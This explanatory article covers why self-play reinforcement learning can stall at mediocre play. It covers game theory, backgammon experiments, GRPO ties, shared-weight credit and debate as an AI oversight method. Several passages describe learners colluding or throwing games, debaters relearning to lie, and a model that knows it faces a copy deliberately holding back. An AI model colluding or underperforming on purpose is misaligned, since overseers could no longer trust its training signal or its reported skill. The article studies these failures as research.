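# Why identical opponents can stop improving in self-play training

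## What is self-play, and what would it mean for it to settle for mediocre play?

Self-play trains a computer program at a competitive task by having it compete against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The method has produced programs that outplay the best humans at backgammon, Go and the video game Dota 2. More recently, researchers have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots. It is also the training method used in debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

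Self-play has a long-known weakness. A player that faces only its own copy doesn't need to play better than that copy, so both can stop improving while remaining evenly matched. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, called this a mediocre stable state, a lasting condition in which competing learners stop improving well short of the best play available.

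### One model in both seats

A policy is the rule a player uses to choose its moves. It assigns a probability to each possible move in a given position. In a language model, the position is the text so far, the move is the next response, and the policy is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, say 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After a batch of games, a gradient update shifts every weight slightly, in the direction that makes well-rewarded moves more probable and badly rewarded ones less probable. Because the update uses only the results and nobody labels the good moves, it takes many games to separate the moves that tend to precede wins from those that preceded a win by chance.

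*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a simple negotiation game, using a single set of weights for both players. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the game text, tells the model whether it is the first or second player. The model writes a move, the game software updates the position, and the same model replies under the other prompt. When the game ends, the winner's responses receive a reward of 1 and the loser's receive −1. Both go into one update, which moves the shared weights towards what the winner did and away from what the loser did. The model can usually learn from this comparison because the two sides faced different positions and made different moves.

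In some games one role has an advantage, as the first player does in noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues allow for this by keeping a running average of the reward for each role in each game and training on the difference between the result and that average. If the first player has been averaging 0.6, another win counts as 0.4 and a loss as −1.6. A result equal to the average contributes nothing to the update.

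Self-play doesn't require agents to share weights, though sharing is convenient. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, mostly with one shared policy. When the researchers gave each agent its own weights, the agents still went through the same six stages of strategy but needed more games.

### What good play means

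In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. The table gives the reward of the player who chooses the row, and the player who chooses the column gets the negative of that number.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a fixed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper, which earns 1 every time. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this means both players choose at random, playing each option a third of the time. The average reward at equilibrium is called the value of the game, which is 0 for rock-paper-scissors. A player following an equilibrium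 strategy earns at least this value on average against any opponent (*Approximate exploitability*, 2020).

Exploitability is how much a best response gains against a strategy, beyond what perfect play would allow. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) calculates it as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the value of the game is 0. Always playing rock has a worst-case payoff of −1, against paper, so its exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, paper is still the best reply. The player loses to paper half the time and beats it a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of −¼ and an exploitability of ¼. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

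That calculation does not involve the opponent the player trained against. Exploitability measures how a strategy does against the opponent that can do best against it, whereas a self-play reward measures how it does against a copy of itself. Gradient updates also make only small changes, so they can stop at a local equilibrium, a pair of strategies that no small change improves, though a large change might.

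### Why an even score is uninformative

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write a two-player zero-sum game as a function φ(v, w), the score of player v against player w. If the game is symmetric, meaning that both players have the same options and prospects, then swapping the players flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When both players are the same, this becomes φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), which is true only if φ(v, v) = 0. Every player, from a random mover to a perfect one, therefore scores zero against itself.

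A lemma in *Best Response Shaping* (2024) extends the point to games with many moves. In a symmetric game, a policy playing itself earns the same expected reward in both seats. If the two rewards must also add up to zero, each seat's expected reward is zero.

Two beginners at chess who keep swapping colours will split the points evenly over a long match, and so will two equally strong grandmasters. They have to swap because White has an advantage. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) makes turn-based games symmetric by counting two games, one from each side, as a single contest. In the table above, two players who always choose rock tie every game, scoring 0, and each has an exploitability of 1. Two players who randomise perfectly also average 0, but nobody can exploit them.

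Experiments have shown that reward can be a poor measure of how well agents play. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes agents whose average reward matched the expected value even though their play was far from equilibrium and more skilled opponents could exploit it. Baker and colleagues had the same problem in hide-and-seek, where the reward could not show whether the two teams were improving evenly or had stagnated. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered a new defence.

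Training against copies has two advantages. A copy is available for any number of games, without anyone having to collect expert play first, and it is always the right strength. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the second advantage with the Elo model, which chess federations use to turn a difference in ratings into a probability of winning, P. The effect of a small gain in strength on P is proportional to P(1 − P). Against an equal, that product is 0.25. Against an opponent the player already beats 99 times in 100, it is about 0.01, so the same improvement raises the probability of winning only about a twenty-fifth as much and gives gradient updates a correspondingly weaker signal.

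Pollack and Blair saw much the same effect in backgammon with a simpler method, altering a network's weights at random and keeping changes that won. They trained networks against fixed opponents of three strengths. Learning against the weak opponent was fast at first and then slowed, while learning against the strong one was very slow to start. Networks that played against themselves did better than all of these, because the chance of winning stayed near 50 per cent throughout. However, because the two sides are evenly matched, the score doesn't indicate how well either one plays.

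### Debate as self-play

Debate is self-play with a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks a winner. Their example is where to go on holiday. One debater, the proposer, answers Alaska. The other, the critic, attacks that answer by suggesting Bali, which sounds warmer. The proposer objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the critic replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of these points beforehand, and only has to weigh them as they come up. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and on training getting close to equilibrium. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018),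 acknowledges that self-play has no theoretical guarantee of reaching optimal play. Some researchers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes this method from the game with a judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one language model play both proposer and critic in debates on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting a half from each gives a zero-sum game with the same equilibria. Leaving aside penalties for length and format, the model's average reward across its two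 roles is therefore always one half, regardless of the quality of the debates.

The split between the roles can change because proposing and criticising are different jobs. A rising share for the proposer might come from better answers, or equally from weaker criticism. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on programs that evolve in competition with one another, points out more generally that one side's score can rise when both sides improve, or both get worse, at different rates.

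### Four kinds of mediocrity

Pollack and Blair use the term "mediocre stable states" for several problems, including early convergence, a narrowing of play, and collusion through draws or thrown games. Cartlidge's thesis distinguishes the failures of competitive learning more finely, which is useful because a fix for one may not fix another. Four conditions in self-play are commonly taken for mediocrity.

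One way self-play can settle for mediocre play is a truce, in which errors go unpunished. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess programs that alternate colours, where every program deliberately loses when it plays black. Each side wins half the games, and neither needs to learn chess. Researchers in this field call this collusion, a term for any behaviour by which competing learners spare each other pressure to improve, whether or not they intend to. Collusion is puzzling in a zero-sum game, because a program that stopped losing on purpose as black would apparently win more games.

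In narrow play, by contrast, the players may punish every error they see, but they practise only part of the game. Cartlidge gives the example of tennis players who discover that their opponents have slow reactions. They hit the ball harder and harder, neglect accuracy and stamina, and are helpless against an all-rounder. Pollack and Blair considered the problem especially common in games without chance, such as chess and noughts and crosses, where a learner can keep playing the same kinds of game.

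In cycling, the learners lose old skills and have to relearn them. A program that always plays rock meets its copy and learns paper; the next version learns scissors, and the one after that goes back to rock. Every version beats its predecessor. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version would also beat all the earlier ones, which is false in games like this. Irving and colleagues worried about a similar loop in debate, in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A cycling policy keeps changing, but its general level of play stays the same.

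The last condition is a lost learning signal, where the rewards don't distinguish better play from worse. In the clearest case, which Cartlidge calls disengagement, one side becomes so dominant that all its opponents get the same low score, and selection can't favor the better ones. This is unlikely between identical players in identical roles, but it can happen when the roles are unequal. If a critic won every debate no matter what the proposer wrote, a careful answer and a careless one would both earn exactly the average reward, and the proposer would learn nothing from either.

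The signal can also vanish when the score is even. Cartlidge describes programs that try to predict coin tosses produced by other programs. Suppose half the predictors always call heads and half always call tails. Together they win 50 per cent of the time, which is all that ideal predictors, guessing at random, could achieve against ideal opponents. Yet each one is very easy to beat. Cartlidge calls this case mediocre stability and reserves "disengagement" for the lopsided one, though in both cases the scores fail to separate good players from bad. The four conditions are not sharply distinct, and one training run can show several at once.

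None of the four is the same as having nothing left to learn. In noughts and crosses, two perfect players draw every game. Their rewards are flat and their policies need never change again, but their exploitability is zero, so no opponent can do better than draw with them. In each of the four conditions, by contrast, the players remain exploitable. (Calculating exploitability in a game much larger than noughts and crosses is hard, so in practice researchers have to estimate it.)

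Even in noughts and crosses, a run of draws is weak evidence that both players are good. Two copies of the same player could always open in the centre and reply in a corner, play soundly from there, and draw every game, as perfect players would. But they would never have seen a corner opening, against which only a reply in the centre saves the draw. If their untrained habit is to reply on an edge, a competent new opponent who opens in a corner will beat them.

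## How can both players fall short in a game where one must lose?

In some games, both players benefit from holding back, as when two shops earn more by avoiding a price war. In a zero-sum game, they can't both benefit, because whatever one player gives up, the other gains. If both play badly, either could do better at the other's expense, so it is hard to see why both would keep playing badly. This reasoning underlies a strong objection from game theory to the idea that self-play can stall at a mediocre level.

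### The minimax objection

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average against anyone, and the second player has a strategy that never concedes more than v on average.

Suppose two players have reached an equilibrium. The first player can't be earning less than v, since it could switch to the strategy that guarantees v. It can't be earning more, since the second player could switch to the strategy that concedes only v. So it earns exactly v. The second player can't gain by changing its strategy, so the first player's strategy earns at least v against every opponent, including ones it has never met. Its exploitability is therefore zero.

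Cartlidge's chess truce fails this test at once, and so does any other weak play that a copy could punish. (The theorem only concerns the game as its rules define it, so it doesn't help if the rules leave a critic indifferent between attacking and conceding.)

Some learning methods provably reach equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, states that self-play converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof for two-player zero-sum games more generally that gradient training with an added penalty comes close to equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) states that gradient learners without such additions generally cycle, diverge or behave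 chaotically.

These proofs are of limited use for large games. For a language model, a state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts just 100 pieces long, so a time polynomial in the number of states could still be impractically long.

The objection is right that a weak pair of strategies cannot survive if the players take every improvement available to them. But gradient training makes only small improvements, estimates them from a sample of games, and may use a reward that depends on more than who won. Any one of these limits can cause self-play to stall.

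### Moves that lose until the player masters them

Suppose a player can open with a move A, which works only if the player follows it with B. Against the current opponent, A followed by B gains 0.5, A without B loses 0.2, and leaving A alone gains nothing. If the player chooses A with probability a and follows it with B with probability b, the average gain is

a × (0.5b − 0.2(1 − b)) = a(0.7b − 0.2).

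The bracket is negative when b is below 2/7 (about 0.29), so every update makes A rarer. The player then has fewer chances to practise B, and the slope of the gain with respect to b, 0.7a, shrinks as a does. Once a reaches 0 with b still below 2/7, the player is at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either number helps, although raising both to 1 would gain 0.5 a game.

The outcome depends on whether b rises past 2/7 before a falls to zero. If small updates adjust a and b directly, the sum a + b changes at a rate of 0.7(a + b − 2/7), so it shrinks if it starts below 2/7 and grows if it starts above. A player that begins with both probabilities at 0.1 permanently abandons A, while one that begins with both at 0.2 learns B in time.

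Neural networks usually compute probabilities with a function that never reaches zero and changes very slowly near it, so the dead end becomes a long plateau. If a starts at 0.5 and b at 0.01, exact gradient updates would eventually lead to B, but only after a fell below one in ten billion. A learner that has to sample its games would in practice never play A again.

The opponent is a copy with the same habits, so it doesn't correct the mistake. It doesn't play A either, so neither player learns to defend against A. The score stays even, but an outsider who had mastered both moves would gain 0.5 per game.

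The trap arises because the player learns the two moves separately. Suppose it instead assigned probabilities to three complete plans: A then B, A without B, and no A. The average gain would then be a weighted sum of the three plans' gains, and shifting any weight from "no A" to "A then B" would immediately increase it. When strategies are written this way, a pair of them is a true equilibrium if neither player can gain by slightly changing its own. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) similarly notes that convergence proofs for one family of penalised gradient methods apply to strategies written as whole plans or in an equivalent form. The same methods have played the board game Stratego surprisingly well with strategies that choose move by move, so the lack of a proof doesn't mean that training will fail.

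*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proves that players can get stuck away from equilibrium in zero-sum games, even when each has only two strategies. Each player adjusts parameters, as a network does, and a smooth function f turns those parameters into the probability of playing one of the strategies. Updates stop when the probabilities reach equilibrium, but they also stop wherever f is flat. For some choices of f, a whole region of starting points leads the players to stop at points that are not equilibria. From starting points that avoid this problem, the players circle the equilibrium forever, though their average play over time converges to it.

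Flokas and colleagues constructed their functions to produce the trap, so the theorem doesn't show how common such traps are. But *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021), by the same three authors, proves that gradient training typically reaches the true solution if the underlying game is strictly convex-concave, which roughly means that each player's payoff bends towards a single best reply. Simple games like rock-paper-scissors lack this property.

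*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence. The researchers had one network play both sides of two small card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. They kept the strategy the same but made the moves hard to carry out. To choose a card or a bet, the player had to walk across a grid to the right square, with exactly enough time to get there. A player that missed the square forfeited, which was penalized more heavily than any ordinary loss. Because the walking could be separated from the card play, the researchers could calculate exploitability exactly.

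When moves required no walking, self-play reached low exploitability in both games. When each Goofspiel move required 10 steps, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. At 20 steps, exploitability stayed at about 6, which Lanier and colleagues describe as no meaningful learning. The agents had failed to find some squares, so they in effect forfeited whenever a move required one of them.

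The researchers then started many training games partway through, from positions in 1,000 games played by a program that walked correctly but chose its cards at random. Exploitability fell much further with the same amount of training. The agents could not have learned strategy from random card choices, so they must have been failing to reach the useful positions before, even though the games were zero-sum and an equilibrium existed throughout.

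### Samples that all end the same way

A learner can also stall when small improvements exist but don't show up in its sample of games. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models, generates several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If one response out of eight wins, with a reward of 1, and the others get 0, the average is 0.125. The difference from the average is 0.875 for the winner and −0.125 for each loser. If all eight receive the same reward, every difference is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

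Suppose only one move wins, and the model plays it with probability 0.01. The chance that it appears at least once in a group of eight is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. The model learns nothing about the move from the other 92.3 per cent of groups. At a probability of 0.0001, only about one group in 1,250 contains the move.

If a response succeeds with probability p, a group of g independent responses ties with probability pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. With groups of eight, most groups tie once p falls below about 0.083. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of groups produced no gradient at the worst point of training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that relative performance was lower when a model failed every attempt at a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. The ties may not have caused the lower performance, since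 harder problems could produce both.

With ties, the average update over all possible groups still favours the winning move, so a large enough sample would find it. More samples would not have helped in the trap with A and B, because the average update there pointed the wrong way. But while groups remain tied, other parts of the training reward still affect the model. In language-model training, these often include a penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting policy, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that in a tied group only this penalty remains. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss and accuracy curves can look stable while this happens, which makes the problem easy to miss.

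Those results concern problems with checkable answers. Self-play contests ought to suffer less, since evenly matched opponents should each win some games and lose others. But this mixture disappears if every game is a draw, or if the same role always wins. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, saw this happen when one language model played both sides of conversational games, such as a negotiation over resources. They measured the variety of results on a scale from 0, when every game ends the same way, to 1, when wins, draws and losses are equally common. After a brief period of exploration, the measure dropped almost to zero. The running average of the reward then matched the result of nearly every game, so the model had almost nothing to learn from. Meanwhile, in the negotiation game, its win rate against a fixed outside opponent fell.

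### When trying hard costs something

Even if the contest is zero-sum, the reward used in training may not be. Kenton and colleagues penalized debaters for length and format. If both debaters write less, both receive a smaller penalty, so they can gain together, which a purely zero-sum reward would not allow.

The Tullock contest, a model from economics, shows the effect. One player puts in effort a and the other puts in effort b. The first player wins a prize of 1 with probability a/(a + b), and its effort is subtracted whether it wins or not, so its average payoff is a/(a + b) − a. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 − a − b, so their combined payoff rises as they put in less effort.

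If b stays fixed, the slope of the first player's payoff with respect to its own effort is b/(a + b)² − 1. When both players put in the same effort e, this becomes 1/(4e) − 1, which is zero at e = 1/4. Each player then wins half the time and puts in 1/4 effort, for a payoff of 1/4. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) has a general formula that gives the same answer and shows that no other equilibrium in fixed efforts exists. If both players put in almost no effort, each would still win half the time and keep nearly 1/2.

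Players that learn separately don't keep their efforts low, even though both would earn more if they did. Against an opponent with effort 0.01, the best response is √0.01 − 0.01 = 0.09, which wins nine times in ten and yields a payoff of 0.81. The best response to 0.09 is 0.21, the best response to that is about 0.248, and the next is 0.25 to three decimal places. Ghosh (2023) proved in *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* that two identical players who take turns replying this way always converge very quickly. For a larger prize, *Agentic Markets* (2025) identifies a region around the equilibrium from which some gradient learners always reach it.

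A penalty on effort doesn't produce a truce by itself, but it does reduce effort. If the penalty per unit of effort is c instead of 1, the equilibrium effort is 1/(4c), so doubling the penalty halves the effort. An outsider who ignored the penalty and put in an effort of 1 would beat a player whose effort is 1/4 four times in five. The trained players are therefore exploitable if only wins count, even though they have found the exact equilibrium of the game they were trained on.

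A game can penalise effort without giving the players a shared interest in avoiding it. Regularised Nash Dynamics penalises each player for departing from a reference strategy and adds the same amount to its opponent's payoff. In the effort contest, this changes the first player's payoff to a/(a + b) − a + b. The added b doesn't depend on the player's own effort, so the equilibrium is still 1/4. But the payoffs now add up to 1 at any level of effort, and each player receives 1/2 whether both work or both slack.

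The penalty still moves the equilibrium away from the original game's. Regularised Nash Dynamics corrects for this by periodically making the current policy the new reference, and it then converges to the original equilibrium, according to *NashDreamer* (2026). A related method that keeps its reference fixed isn't guaranteed to converge there and levels off at an exploitability above zero.

### Sharing weights

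Two separate learners abandon low effort because each gains by playing harder than the other. When a single set of weights plays both sides, any change in effort applies to both, so neither side gains an edge. The behavior it learns then depends on how the update assigns credit.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average reward when it has weights x and its opponent has weights y. In a symmetric zero-sum game, every player averages zero against itself, so u(x, x) = 0 for every x. Trying to improve the model by differentiating u(x, x) would therefore always give a gradient of zero. Any change that helped the first copy would help the second just as much, and the two effects would cancel.

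Self-play works because each update treats the opponent as fixed. Suppose x and y are the two players' skill levels and the first player's score is u(x, y) = x − y. With y fixed, the slope in x is 1, so the update raises x. The opponent, a copy of the player, then gets the new weights, and the score returns to zero, but both players are better than before. In a language model, this means applying each side's reward only to its own moves. If the winner's reward were applied to both sides' moves, the effects would average out to zero over many games.

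Identical players are not a problem in themselves. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes that two separate learners that start from the same strategy and follow the same rule have identical strategies at every step. Each learner still adjusts only its own play.

*Best Response Shaping* proves the cancellation for games with many moves. It also shows that, in any symmetric game, sending credit through both copies is equivalent to rewarding each player with the sum of the two rewards. That sum is always zero in a zero-sum game, but in other games it encourages cooperation, which was the purpose of the method. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to defect, agents trained partly in this way learned to cooperate first and then copy the opponent's last move. Agents trained without it opened by defecting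 and did not cooperate with copies of themselves.

A version of the cancellation can arise by accident in GRPO. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that writes strategies for both players in a single response. If the trainer scores that response once as the first player, with reward r, and once as the second, with reward −r, and puts both scores in the same group, the same text receives equal pushes in opposite directions, which cancel exactly in every sample. This doesn't happen when each player has its own copy of the model, and Nie and colleagues avoided it by rewarding each response for low exploitability.

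Sending credit through both copies has a different result in the effort contest. If both copies spend effort x, each wins half the time and earns 1/2 − x. The chance of winning doesn't change with x, so the slope reflects only the effort each copy spends.

| Effort of both copies | Slope with the opponent fixed | Slope through both copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
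| 0.50 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the opponent fixed, training moves effort towards 1/4, whether it starts above or below that value, but with credit through both copies, training reduces effort to zero. The reward curve still improves, because each copy's reward rises from 1/4 to 1/2 as effort falls.

Standard self-play for language models doesn't assign credit this way. Wang and colleagues describe an update that gives each role credit only for its own turns, and Liu and colleagues' method does the same. Shared weights alone therefore don't cause gradient training to produce a truce, although a model that knew it was facing a copy might hold back deliberately.

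### Pricing algorithms that stop competing

Economists have studied whether independent learning algorithms can end up cooperating without anyone intending it. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, analysed simple algorithms that estimate what each action earns, usually choose the action with the higher estimate, and occasionally experiment. In a prisoner's dilemma, competing is always the better choice for each player, yet these algorithms can spend most of their time cooperating.

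The cause is out-of-date estimates. While both algorithms keep prices high, each records a good return from high prices. One of them experiments with a lower price, earns more and switches to it. The other soon follows, and with both prices low, the estimated return from low prices falls. The algorithms now rarely try high prices, so the estimate for high prices barely changes from when both were charging them. Eventually high prices look better again and both algorithms return to them, without either having threatened or signalled to the other. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and prove that it disappears if the algorithms update the estimates for all their actions at the same speed.

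In other models the algorithms can respond to what happened earlier. Possnig (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, studied firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. When the algorithms considered only the last price, they could learn the competitive equilibrium. With certain richer records of the past, they never settled there and sometimes learned to restrict output, using spells of high output as punishment. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, proved a stronger result for learners that experiment less when they are doing well. The worst-off player is the most likely to disturb an arrangement, so the arrangements that give the worst-off player the most are the ones that last. If the firms are patient, remember enough and can monitor one another accurately, every firm earns more than competitive profits in every lasting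 outcome.

Possnig cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by 28 per cent after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. Simulations have drawn more criticism. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, note that two algorithms in a well-known experiment needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn to collude, and that such results tend to depend on identical settings. In their own simulations, collusion was much weaker when the firms had different costs and chose their strategies rationally. That criticism applies less to self-play, where millions of games are routine and the players are identical by design.

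The larger difference is that pricing is not zero-sum. Two firms can both earn more because their customers pay the difference. In a symmetric zero-sum game, two identical players average zero whether both try hard or neither does, so their past payoffs would give them no reason to return to a truce. The selection effect that Wang and Wu found would not apply either, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives a player the same payoff. The comparison becomes relevant when training adds penalties to the game, and even then the two players together can gain no more than the penalties they avoid.

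## What did early self-taught game programs reveal?

Pollack and Blair trace the idea of having computers teach themselves games to Arthur Samuel's draughts program of 1959 and to MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses learner that Donald Michie described in 1961. Researchers later mostly gave up the idea because self-taught programs coped badly with large games and developed eccentric strategies. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, an earlier account of their experiments, Pollack and Blair noted that such programs could draw against themselves but played poorly against people and other programs.

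Backgammon was the exception. Two players roll dice to move their pieces in opposite directions around a board of 24 points, and the first to get every piece off the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from any position by having it play both sides of each game. The training method, called temporal-difference (TD) learning, shifted the previous estimate towards the new one after each move, and shifted the last estimate towards the actual result at the end of the game. Blair and Pollack recount in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* that the self-taught network eventually overtook one that had learned from expert moves. TD-Gammon, a later version with some hand-crafted features, played at world master level.

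Pollack and Blair doubted that TD learning deserved most of the credit. They suspected that backgammon itself and an opponent that improved along with the learner mattered more. If so, a much cruder learning method should also work.

### A champion and its mutants

The network had 3,980 weights. It took in 197 numbers describing the board, passed them through 20 intermediate, or "hidden", units and produced a single score. The program scored every position it could legally reach and moved to the best one. All the weights started at zero. The learning method, hill-climbing, added a little random noise to each of the current champion's weights and played the resulting challenger against the champion. A challenger that won more than half the games became the new champion.

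The networks improved rapidly at first, but then "sank into mediocrity". Pollack and Blair blamed their method of picking winners. The dice decide so many games that two similar players are hard to tell apart. Suppose a challenger would win 55 per cent of games in the long run, 5 percentage points above an even share. Luck alone typically shifts the score by 5 points over 100 games, and halving that typical error takes 400 games. In a short contest, a lucky novice could easily displace a well-tested champion. Pollack and Blair called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990. Finding a good player and keeping it are separate problems, and Benford and Lehre have since developed a way to prove when algorithms of this general type reliably keep an equilibrium after finding it.

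To reduce the effect of luck, Pollack and Blair played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls but the sides swapped, so two identical networks would always win one game each. They also stopped replacing the champion with a successful challenger and instead moved the champion's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's, so a lucky win would leave most of the champion's decisions unchanged. At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. The requirement rose to five out of six after 10,000 generations (rounds of challenge) and to seven out of eight after 70,000.

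The table shows how these rules affect two challengers, one that wins 45 per cent of its games in the long run and one that wins 55 per cent. For simplicity, it treats the games as independent.

| Wins required | Weaker challenger succeeds | Stronger challenger succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 24% | 39% |
| 5 of 6 | 7% | 16% |
| 7 of 8 | 2% | 6% |

The weaker challenger succeeds more than half as often as the stronger one under the first rule, but less than a third as often under the last. However, the last rule also makes a better player fail 94 times in 100, which slows learning.

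Pollack and Blair measured progress against PUBEVAL, a program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Their network's share of wins rose from zero to about 33 per cent in 20,000 generations and then faltered at times. With the stricter contests, it reached 40 per cent by generation 100,000, and their best players won about 45 per cent. Later networks also beat earlier ones fairly consistently. In a test of the final stage, when players only have to get their pieces off the board, the average number of rolls fell from 22 to under 19, compared with 16.6 for PUBEVAL.

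Progress faltered because challengers succeeded more often as the champion improved, the opposite of what Pollack and Blair had expected. The researchers took the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and made 1,000 random variants of each at each of 11 distances from the original. The variants of later champions won a larger share of their games. A small change to a mature network alters only a few of its moves, so the variant is nearly as good as the original. Many such variants then pass a short contest by luck, and the champion drifts.

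The success was fragile. Only one of ten more runs with the same schedule produced a competitive player. The other nine switched to stricter contests before enough challengers were succeeding, which reduced their success further. Pollack and Blair then tightened the contests only when challengers had succeeded more than 15 per cent of the time over 1,000 generations. All ten runs under this rule produced competitive players, although none was quite as good as the original. Both sets of runs used the same game, network and closely matched opponent, so an even match was not enough to keep learning going.

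Self-play still did better than training against fixed opponents in the comparison described earlier. The fixed opponents were networks frozen at generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The champion and its mutant each played the same frozen network with the same dice, and the champion's weights changed only if it lost every game and the mutant won every game. In self-play the champion was the opponent, so training could also correct the opponent's weaknesses. A frozen opponent keeps its weaknesses, and a learner can keep exploiting them without getting better at the game overall.

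### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed their players had reached about the level of Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that TD learning was not essential. They had not been able to compare the two directly. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, Tesauro (1998) ran his old networks against PUBEVAL under their testing procedure, with 10,000 games each.

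| Network | Hidden units | Wins against PUBEVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, typical | 20 | about 40% |
| Hill-climbing, best | 20 | 45% |
| TD learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| TD learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| TD learning | 40 | 60.2% |

For networks of the same size, the gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points. Tesauro estimated that this corresponds to 400 to 550 points in the rating system that human tournaments use, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. His network was also at a slight disadvantage because it had learned to value double wins, which didn't count extra in the test.

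He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear strategy, which multiplies each board feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. Such a strategy can't represent a lone piece being dangerous in one position and harmless in another. The network's hidden units could in principle represent this, because each one passes its input z through an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Near zero, though, the curve is almost the straight line 1/2 + z/4. At z = 0.2 the function gives 0.5498 and the line gives 0.55, whereas at z = 3 they give 0.95 and 1.25. If the weights are small enough to keep z near zero, all 20 hidden units together can do no more than a single linear formula.

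When Tesauro repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best player won 41 per cent against PUBEVAL, and its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. PUBEVAL uses two linear formulas, one for most of the game and one for the final race, so his player, which never matched it, had probably learned nothing more complicated than a linear formula. He did not know why it had not learned more. Random changes to thousands of weights might be too inefficient, or the training might have needed far longer.

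Tesauro called it surprising that hill-climbing worked at all, but his figures refute the claim that the two methods had reached similar levels. Both trained by self-play on the same game with almost the same network, yet hill-climbing stopped well below the other method. This is an unusually clear example of self-play stopping short of what the network could achieve. Since the other conditions were so similar, the hill-climber was probably held back by the way it learned.

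### Learning as a game about the game

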